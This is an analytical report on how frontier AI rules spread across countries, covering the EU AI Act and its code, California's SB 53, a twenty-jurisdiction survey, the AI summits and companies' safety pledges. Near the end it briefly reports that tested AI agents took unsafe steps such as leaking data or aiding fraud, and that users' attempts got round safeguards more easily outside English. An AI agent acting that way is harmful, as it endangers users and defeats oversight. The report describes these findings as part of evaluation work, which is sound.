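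The law did not seem to deter large investors. In 2025, after parliament had passed it, Amazon and the South Korean conglomerate SK announced a data centre in Ulsan costing about $5 billion, and Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and leading companies. These were still only plans, and South Korea's chip industry and public subsidies would have attracted investors anyway. At most, they show that a mild law, known in advance, does not necessarily deter large companies. Small companies could still suffer without making the news, and nobody can judge the effect of the fines until the grace period ends.

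### Japan's 2025 law

Japan chose to promote AI through a law that carries no penalties. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Under the act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The act also set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

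Japan already regulated AI lightly before 2025. It had no general AI law, and since 2019 its copyright law has given developers unusually wide freedom to train on protected works. Yet Stanford HAI counted less than $1 billion of private AI investment there in 2024, compared with $2.6 billion in France. In a survey for the Japanese communications ministry's 2025 white paper, 26.7 per cent of respondents in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 59.2 per cent in Germany and 68.8 per cent in the United States.

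These figures show that light regulation was not enough to attract investors or users. They predate the new law, so they can't be used to judge whether it is working. American cloud companies announced some of their largest Japanese investments in 2024, also before the law, so those investments can't be credited to it. The government argued for the law partly on the grounds that many Japanese people felt uneasy about AI, which implies that more trust would help the industry.

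### Trust, adoption and avoided accidents

A safety rule can bring in business if it makes customers more willing to buy, but there is little good evidence of how much. The European Commission cites a survey in which 96 per cent of organisations said the benefits of spending on privacy outweighed the costs. Cisco, which sells security products, conducted the survey among privacy and security professionals, whose jobs depend on such spending. The Commission also cites an estimate by the French data protection regulator, which has an interest in the answer too, that the GDPR prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses by encouraging companies to invest in cybersecurity. The Commission's staff admit that the GDPR's economic effects are hard to separate from other changes.

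Adoption figures don't show much effect of the AI Act in either direction. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025, after the Act had come into force but before most of it applied. In 2025 the share was 42 per cent in Denmark and about 5 per cent in Romania. The Act applies in both countries, so skills, company size and digital infrastructure probably explain far more of the difference than it does.

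Accidents can be much more expensive than compliance. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permit. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. A test that caught the fault beforehand could have saved the company far more than it cost. Cruise's rival Waymo continued to operate under the same state rules, so the accident did not destroy the local industry.

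One accident isn't enough to estimate how often regulation prevents such losses. The estimate is even harder to make for frontier AI, because the worst accidents have not happened and a disaster that a rule prevents never appears in the economic data. A rule's cost is therefore easier to measure than its main benefit, and a government that counted only what it could measure would regulate frontier AI too little. But a rule that doesn't reduce the danger wastes money, so governments also need evidence that the tests they require can find dangerous behaviour.

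## Whether one jurisdiction's rules spread without a treaty

Companies sometimes follow one market's strict rules everywhere because running two versions of a product would cost more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. If frontier developers treated EU law this way, people in Lagos could get some of the protection a treaty would give them.

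*Brussels effect or experimentalism* distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU standards to all their products, from a de jure effect, in which other governments use EU law as a template. Forecasts made before the AI Act passed disagreed about both. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both effects for parts of the law, and thought the de facto effect was most likely among large American companies selling high-risk systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited Brussels effect. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for those systems.

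### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread through companies when five conditions hold. Its market must be too valuable to abandon, and its regulators must have the skill and legal power to enforce the rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product that meets them is acceptable in most other places. Whatever the rules target must be unable to escape them by moving. Making different versions of the product for different markets must be impossible or too expensive.

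The EU easily meets the condition on market size. A developer spends the same amount on training a model whether or not Europeans buy it, so leaving the European market would save little. But a developer can also delay its European launch, as Meta did with its AI assistant, and this costs less than staying out altogether.

Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has strong powers on paper. interface's *From Code to Compliance* argues that success depends on building up the office's capacity and managing its relationship with its American counterpart, whose mission includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. The office has bought some of the expertise it lacks. According to Schwab and colleagues, it sought outside help with five areas of risk, and the American evaluator METR has a contract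 to help it assess one of them, the risk of losing control of a model.

EU rules are stricter than most on testing and risk management, but not on everything. China, for example, requires developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and control political content. A model that complies with EU rules would still need changes before its developer could offer it in China.

The condition on mobility favours the EU, because a developer can move its headquarters but can't take European customers with it. The Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and it can also cover a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing from the London law firm Slaughter and May, points out that a single image generated in America and shared on European social media could bring the AI system's provider within the law. The Commission's guidance says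 that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough, but it does not explain what a provider must do to qualify for that exception.

The last condition, the cost of varying the product, is the most contested for frontier AI. Whether it holds depends on what EU law requires developers to do.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 turns these broad duties into specific steps that providers can take to comply, according to the OECD's policy database. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

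Under the safety chapter, a developer must identify a model's systemic risks before releasing it in the EU or updating it significantly. It must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether the result is acceptable, and add safeguards if it isn't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this went far beyond industry practice at the time.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, but no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that the code is a set of non-binding guidelines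 for showing compliance with duties the Act imposes.

Signing the code does not guarantee safety from prosecution either. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the law firm Slaughter and May doubts that the "increased trust" the Commission promises signatories would protect them after a major failure. But the firm thinks companies that refuse to sign face more risk, unless they have good arguments that their own methods satisfy the Act. The EU's 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid, so a company that has not signed can still choose different methods.

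Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to learn whether the office would impose such a fine on an American developer, particularly when the US government has used tariffs to fight EU digital laws.

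The law may also miss some capable models. Developers can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Slaughter and May note that, under the Commission's guidelines, the computing power that went into the larger model does not count towards the student's total. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

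### The same model with different paperwork

In *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026), summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that companies can confine most AI compliance to Europe. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum their own law requires. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might require changes to the model itself, provided it specifies them early enough to affect development.

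Iradukunda, in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025), replies in effect that the code already requires such changes, because its safety measures apply to the whole model rather than to particular products built on it. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so on this account the code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

When a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, as part of its duty to reduce that risk, the results apply to every copy of the model, wherever its users live. But the developer can send the report to the AI Office without showing American customers anything.

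The developer then has three possible safeguards. It could remove hazardous virology papers from the training data. Users everywhere would then get the safer model, because a less restricted version would need another training run. It could instead train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Making a second version without this training would be fairly inexpensive, but serving different models by region often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power, according to Slaughter and May. The third option is a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous questions and answers. The developer could easily switch this off outside Europe.

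Security is harder to vary by region. Someone who stole a model from a data centre in Virginia could use it against people in Europe, so protecting only the European copies would achieve little. But a developer could easily vary release dates, selling a model in America while still working on the safeguards that Europe required.

Iradukunda is therefore right about training data and security and mostly right about refusals, while Christoph is right about reports, filters and release dates. Because the code generally lets developers choose their safeguards, a company determined to confine the cost to Europe would have some ways to do it.

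A safeguard that a company applies worldwide might have nothing to do with EU law. Developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, before the AI Office could enforce anything, and they had their own reasons to avoid helping to cause an epidemic. A safeguard that a company adopted everywhere and attributed to a European rule would be better evidence of EU influence.

### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

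The EU's rule on labelling AI-generated content is an example of a rule spreading without a treaty. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required providers of AI systems to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it adds an imperceptible watermark to text at the model level, so the mark appears whichever Claude product a customer uses. The company applies the marks worldwide, not only for European users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

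Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may have marked all of its output to save computing power rather than to follow EU policy everywhere. That would still be a Brussels effect, because under Bradford's theory rules spread when it costs too much to vary the product. The company also had a legal reason to do so, since text generated in Texas can end up in France.

OpenAI responded to the same rule differently. Its watermarking focuses mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Whether a rule has a worldwide effect or a smaller one can therefore depend on how each company responds.

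The watermark also has limits as a safety measure. Axios notes that heavy rewriting may remove it, and that it may appear on a person's own writing if Claude only proofread it. Some users objected that watermarking alters the model's choice of words, although Anthropic says readers can't notice the difference. Users outside Europe had no vote on the rule that led to this change. A watermark costs a developer far less than delaying a model for safety work, so the case is weak evidence that companies would apply the EU's most expensive duties worldwide.

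### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI also reaches other countries, but the state does not need to threaten OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with the loss of a market because they are based there. The table compares the California law, SB 53, as passed in 2025, with the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
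| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incidents to report | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and serious security breaches | "Critical safety incidents", including deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control |
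| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; two to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Main recipient | European AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but none of California's. The laws also require developers to report different incidents. If a model caused widespread discrimination without injuring anyone, its developer might have to report it to the EU but not to California. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither law combines small incidents that together reveal a larger problem, or requires faster reporting when the harm would be irreversible.

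A developer can comply with both laws by following the lower threshold and the shorter deadline. Two jurisdictions can therefore produce a stricter combined standard than either set alone, without an agreement between them. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. Regulators in Kenya can read these frameworks as easily as regulators in California. Incident reports, however, go to particular authorities, and neither law requires developers to send them to Kenya.

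Iradukunda proposes that such countries record serious incidents under the same categories of harm as the EU code and share them with the AI Office, which can investigate a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Schwab and colleagues report that Iradukunda also cautions that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements. A withdrawal in Europe would not by itself protect Kenyans, but the investigation might expose a fault that the developer would then fix everywhere.

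### What twenty jurisdictions have written into their rules

Few governments have copied the AI Act as a whole. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* cites Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the European model. Beyond Peru, it found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill has since lapsed. Slaughter and May also see similarities to the EU Act in South Korea's AI Basic Act and in New York's rules on using AI in recruitment.

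The survey by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, is much more detailed. It covers the EU, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The researchers chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the results don't represent middle powers in general.

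Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such models. They excluded defence documents and companies' voluntary pledges. From the 101 documents included, they extracted provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped find and classify most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. Where a completed search found nothing, the team recorded an absence, so that readers would not mistake it for a gap in the search.

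Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight. Half the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. All 12 British provisions come from laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to developers of general-purpose models.

The gap between activity and legal force is clearest in evaluation. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were binding, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. According to the survey's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's act as a binding evaluation duty that reaches developers. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

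The survey lists 90 bans on uses of AI, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes, so most can take effect only after someone has misused a model or caused harm. Fifty-six per cent of the bans do not specify who would detect a breach. The survey also lists 27 incident-reporting provisions, but only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of these are European and the third applies to Brazilian courts.

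Some of the EU's lead comes from the method. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU covers them so fully. The counts also measure how much text a jurisdiction has written rather than how strict its rules are. These limits don't affect the finding that most provisions lack legal force.

The survey offers little support for a de jure Brussels effect on frontier AI. Other governments have borrowed the EU's idea of high-risk uses more readily than its separate category of general-purpose models. Apart from the EU, only South Korea uses a computing threshold, and it adds two further tests. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose binding duties on developers, but none has passed. The later text of Chile's bill closely follows the AI Act, but two Chilean experts expected the bill to go no further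 in its present form.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism* argues that experimentalist governance better describes the Act's influence. In this approach, governments pursue broadly similar goals in different ways and revise their rules as they learn from one another. The variety in the survey fits the idea of similar goals pursued differently, but a single snapshot can't show whether governments are learning from one another.

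A de facto effect can even reduce the pressure to copy a law, as in Switzerland. The only Swiss provisions in the survey are prohibitions, and an expert reviewer attributed the lack of others to Swiss reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. Switzerland therefore avoids having to legislate, but depends on decisions in Brussels about how strictly to enforce the Act.

### How standards bodies turn duties into tests

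A legal duty can spread only if companies know what it requires. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. A company selling recruitment software also needs to know which errors to measure, for which groups of applicants and on what data, and technical standards provide those details.

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a product safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. The Commission asks two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard, and their joint committee on AI drafts it. National standards organisations comment and vote. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which triggers the legal presumption of compliance.

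American, Chinese and European standards organisations all belong to ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. European committees can adopt an international standard instead of writing their own, which makes compliance easier for exporters and gives non-Europeans some influence over what EU law means in practice. But an international standard may not fit the law. For instance, ISO/IEC 42001, which the two bodies' joint AI committee produced, concerns how an organisation is managed, while the AI Act's high-risk rules concern the safety of a particular product.

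National bodies send engineers, consultants, academics and officials to these committees, and consumer groups and trade unions can also take part. Drafting takes years of meetings, which a large technology company can staff more easily than a charity can. Some of the questions are political as well as technical. For example, deciding how much worse recruitment software may perform for older applicants than for younger ones is a judgement about fairness.

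Most governments have not reached this stage. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions requiring safety tests name the test without giving a benchmark or defining failure. Only two provisions, one European and one British, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the central question for biological weapons. A government that copied a European duty would therefore not know when a model had failed.

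No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. The European Policy Centre's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards. The code is a reasonable substitute, but it doesn't carry the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard. The delay weakens the EU's influence abroad. Christoph warns that companies without clear guidance build temporary compliance systems around their own reading of the law, and that these are expensive to unify later. A company that has built separate procedures for Europe has less reason to apply European standards elsewhere.

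The law firm Slaughter and May describes a voluntary American scheme that gives the federal government access to some frontier models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body under federal oversight, with independent experts on its board. Slaughter and May thinks testing by outsiders could have more force than the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to developers, and that the EU could end up following rules set elsewhere. If that happened, European committees would be adapting American tests that the developers being tested had a large part in designing.

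## What AI summits and voluntary pledges have changed

Before the EU and California passed laws on frontier AI, governments relied almost entirely on developers' promises, and most still do. Developers have made many of these promises at the AI summits that began in 2023. A summit can change what companies do, improve what governments know about AI, or simply raise its host's standing. Changes in company conduct matter most for safety but are the hardest to attribute to a summit, because a company may have had its own reasons for doing what it promised.

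### Four summits compared

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's main aim | Agreement on frontier dangers | Company pledges on safety, with innovation and inclusion added | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest | Adoption and a larger role for developing countries |
| Support for the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU; 27 and the EU for a ministers' statement | About 60 countries and organisations | About 90 countries and organisations |
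| Who refused | No major AI power | China (ministers' statement) | United States and Britain | No major AI power |
| Promises on frontier risk | To study the risks together | Companies to set limits, ministers to work on shared ones | Nothing specific | None |
| Investment announced | No national total | No national total | €109 billion for France, €200 billion for the EU | More than $250 billion for India |

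The United States and China both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. It committed them to little beyond more research and meetings. The summit's most lasting product was the international expert report that Yoshua Bengio has led ever since.

Governments and companies went further in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that 27 countries and the EU backed an agreement in which ministers committed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit.

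The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Its closing statement contained nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention Bengio's report, according to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that companies presented their safety frameworks outside the official venue, in hotels around the city. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, while Vice-President Vance warned against over-regulation. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 signatory countries, and ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* counts 60 countries and organisations.

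The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers two days after its release, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By March, the United States and 91 other countries and organisations had endorsed it, including China and the rest of the G7, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Britain therefore signed a text that left out frontier AI, a year after it had rejected the Paris statement for saying too little about security. It took the same side as the United States both times, which suggests that its stated objection in Paris was not its only reason for refusing to sign.

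### Why the agenda moved from safety to economic opportunity

Every summit host had an economic motive, so that motive alone can't explain why some of them put safety first. It may explain why others dropped subjects that might put investors off, since the large investment announcements came in Paris and New Delhi, where the official texts covered frontier risk least. But South Korea also wanted to become a leading AI country, and it obtained the strongest promises of the series. France was still trying to attract data centres in November 2026, when it held another meeting, this time on the dangers of frontier models.

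American policy explains the weak wording better than it explains the change of subject. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, but France had named it the "AI Action Summit" and chosen most of its themes while Joe Biden was still president. The change of president helps explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris. In New Delhi, the United States accepted a declaration that refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and Brookings infers that it may support such cooperation while rejecting global governance. A host that wanted the United States to sign had good reason to avoid stronger commitments.

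The priorities of developing countries explain most of the new emphasis at the New Delhi summit. Twenty-eight countries took part in the Bletchley declaration, while more than 100 sent delegates to India, most of them from countries with no frontier AI developer. Brookings attributes the new emphasis to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of exclusion. Governments' submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue later in 2026 showed the same priorities.

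Four summits are too few to separate these causes with confidence, especially since the host, the guest list and the American president all changed within two years. The most likely explanation is that France's economic aims set the agenda in Paris and the wider membership reinforced the change in New Delhi.

Participants still worried about frontier risk. In New Delhi, Sam Altman said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, according to IAPS. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors were discussing loss of control and national security more urgently than ever, though the official outcome included neither subject.

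### What the hosts gained

India opened its summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. More than 20 heads of state came. Nolan concludes that if India wanted to look like a major player in the AI investment boom, it largely succeeded.

The investment totals are less solid than the publicity suggested. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance will spend its $110 billion over seven years, and Adani has until 2035 to spend its $100 billion. At an even pace, they would invest a little over $50 billion in the first two years, about a quarter of the $200 billion that India's electronics minister expected the country to receive in that time. Microsoft's plans for developing countries built on $17.5 billion it had promised India the year before.

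The French total has a similar weakness, because as much as €50 billion of the €109 billion depended on one planned data-centre campus with Emirati backing. Summits give companies a reason to announce their plans where a president or prime minister will welcome them. None of these figures shows how much the companies would have invested anyway.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of whether summit pledges change conduct, because they were fairly specific and had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included American and Chinese companies, which the law firm Freshfields considered particularly significant because the two countries regulate technology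 so differently.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* sets out the main promises. Signatories would assess their models' risks before release, decide which severe risks they would regard as intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached that level of risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. Each company could choose its own thresholds.

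The original 16 firms also agreed to publish frameworks explaining all this before the Paris summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How far they kept their promises

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

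The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) notes that Chinese law requires labelling and incident reporting, which gives Chinese companies a stronger basis for accountability on some points than their Western rivals have. Even so, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no published framework when the institute collected evidence for its next audit, in June 2026.

Publishing a safety framework is a modest achievement if the framework doesn't specify when the company would act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

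Only four of the 12 companies scored above 10 per cent for giving measurable thresholds of danger. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10 per cent for saying how well its safeguards had to work, for example by requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass them succeed. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a company had crossed its own threshold.

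Some of the shortfall comes from how strict the test is, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each point would have scored 54 per cent, so most could do far better without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the documents promised, and a company may do more or less than that. They belong to SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third.

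A safety threshold means little if the company that set it can remove it, as xAI did in 2025. Its draft framework set specific limits on what its models could do. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded those limits in cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

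Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also diluted or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, much as developers in a stag hunt would. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose the seven experts who graded the companies, so its grades deserve some caution, but anyone can check the changes to the pledges by comparing the old and new policies.

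Compliance on outside testing is hard to measure, partly because companies had only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" under the Seoul text. A developer that never allowed one would not clearly have broken its pledge. Britain's AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years, but it did not test all of them before release. There is no complete public record of such tests, so there is no reliable figure for the share of new models that had one.

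The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a commitment to outside audits. But none of the nine companies in its 2026 index got more than a C+ for risk assessment, which covers both internal and external tests, and four failed. Only five companies answered the institute's questions about who had tested their models and whether the testers had financial ties to the companies.

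### What companies would have done without the pledge

Three of the 12 frameworks predate the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published the third four days before companies signed in Seoul. These companies would probably have written frameworks anyway, though the summits may have hurried them. Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley meeting, and Google DeepMind probably timed its framework for the Seoul summit.

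The pledge mattered more to companies that had no framework. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February, within days of the Paris summit. No law yet required them to, and three competitors are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same fortnight by chance, so the timing is good evidence that the deadline caused them to publish.

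There is less evidence that the pledge changed how companies treat dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some new models set off early warnings under their developers' frameworks in 2025. The safeguards against biological misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI added that year are the clearest cases of a framework affecting a release, but both companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit.

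Companies have also kept earlier voluntary promises selectively. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their trained models from theft. Strong security is expensive and is harder for outsiders to inspect than a watermark.

The pledge may eventually matter most for the laws that followed it. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, so it must give the European AI Office the kind of safety framework it never published after Seoul.

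Lawmakers could have taken the idea from Anthropic's policy without any summit, but by 2025 a legal requirement was harder to oppose as unworkable because a dozen companies had already accepted the idea in principle. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law now seems to influence developers more than the original promise does.

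### What the safety institutes learned together

Governments meeting in Seoul also agreed to link their new AI safety institutes in a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the EU but not China. It has mainly run the same tests in several countries and compared the results.

For the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a document. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score. Under a future agreement, two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and still disagree about whether it had passed.

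In the second exercise, which reported in June 2025, the teams tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, particularly when users tried to get round them. The teams used another AI model to grade many of the answers and found that people still needed to check its judgements.

A third exercise in 2025 examined whether AI agents would leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes learned that someone has to read the record of what an agent did as well as check its final score, since an agent may take unsafe steps on the way to a harmless result.

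The institutes learned more about how to test models than about how dangerous the newest ones are. They tested models that anyone could already download, so that every member could run them. They examine unreleased models separately, under private agreements with developers, and no country has to share what it learns.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes their joint work more precisely and omits the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had both removed from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The change was probably intended in part to keep Washington involved, and it seems to have worked, since Brookings reported in March 2026 that the American centre was still convening the network. The members gave up little in return, because they had never had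 any joint power over the release of a model and they continued testing.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Macron held a smaller meeting on 9 November 2026, where about 50 people, most of them on video, discussed the risks of frontier AI. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and is open to further endorsements.

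Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have joined almost at once. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, includes them but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Andy Burnham joined the discussion and offered British expertise, but does not mention a signature. The text was also changing, with verification among the urgent priorities in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Canadian version.

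The Call goes beyond the Seoul commitments in several ways. Developers promise to have a means of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which a government cannot regulate if it controls only the market. Signatories will publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a common format and in a public repository that they will set up. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders.

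The most demanding promises in the Paris Call are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that allows little outside testing now could continue to do so. On serious incidents, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

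The Paris Call's lack of deadlines is a serious weakness, because no one can yet say that a signatory is late. After Seoul, METR could identify the companies that had failed to publish a framework because they had promised one by a particular date. The Call also sets no shared limits on risk, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul agreed to work on them, and it doesn't repeat the companies' promise to withhold a model they cannot make safe.

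Who did not sign matters as much as the wording. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Only five of the ten companies that signed had been among the 20 in Seoul, and none is Chinese. Several of the other five, such as the video company Synthesia, do not build frontier models. Mistral signed even though, as of June, it had not published the framework it promised in 2024.

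Despite the missing signatures, Washington and Google have backed other voluntary pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the White House agreed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leading developers in September 2026 and added deadlines in December. The companies are to have safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by the end of January 2027. No penalty for missing a deadline is known. Also in December, Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad statements that grew out of a meeting with King Charles and call for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". They contain fewer verifiable commitments than the Paris Call does.

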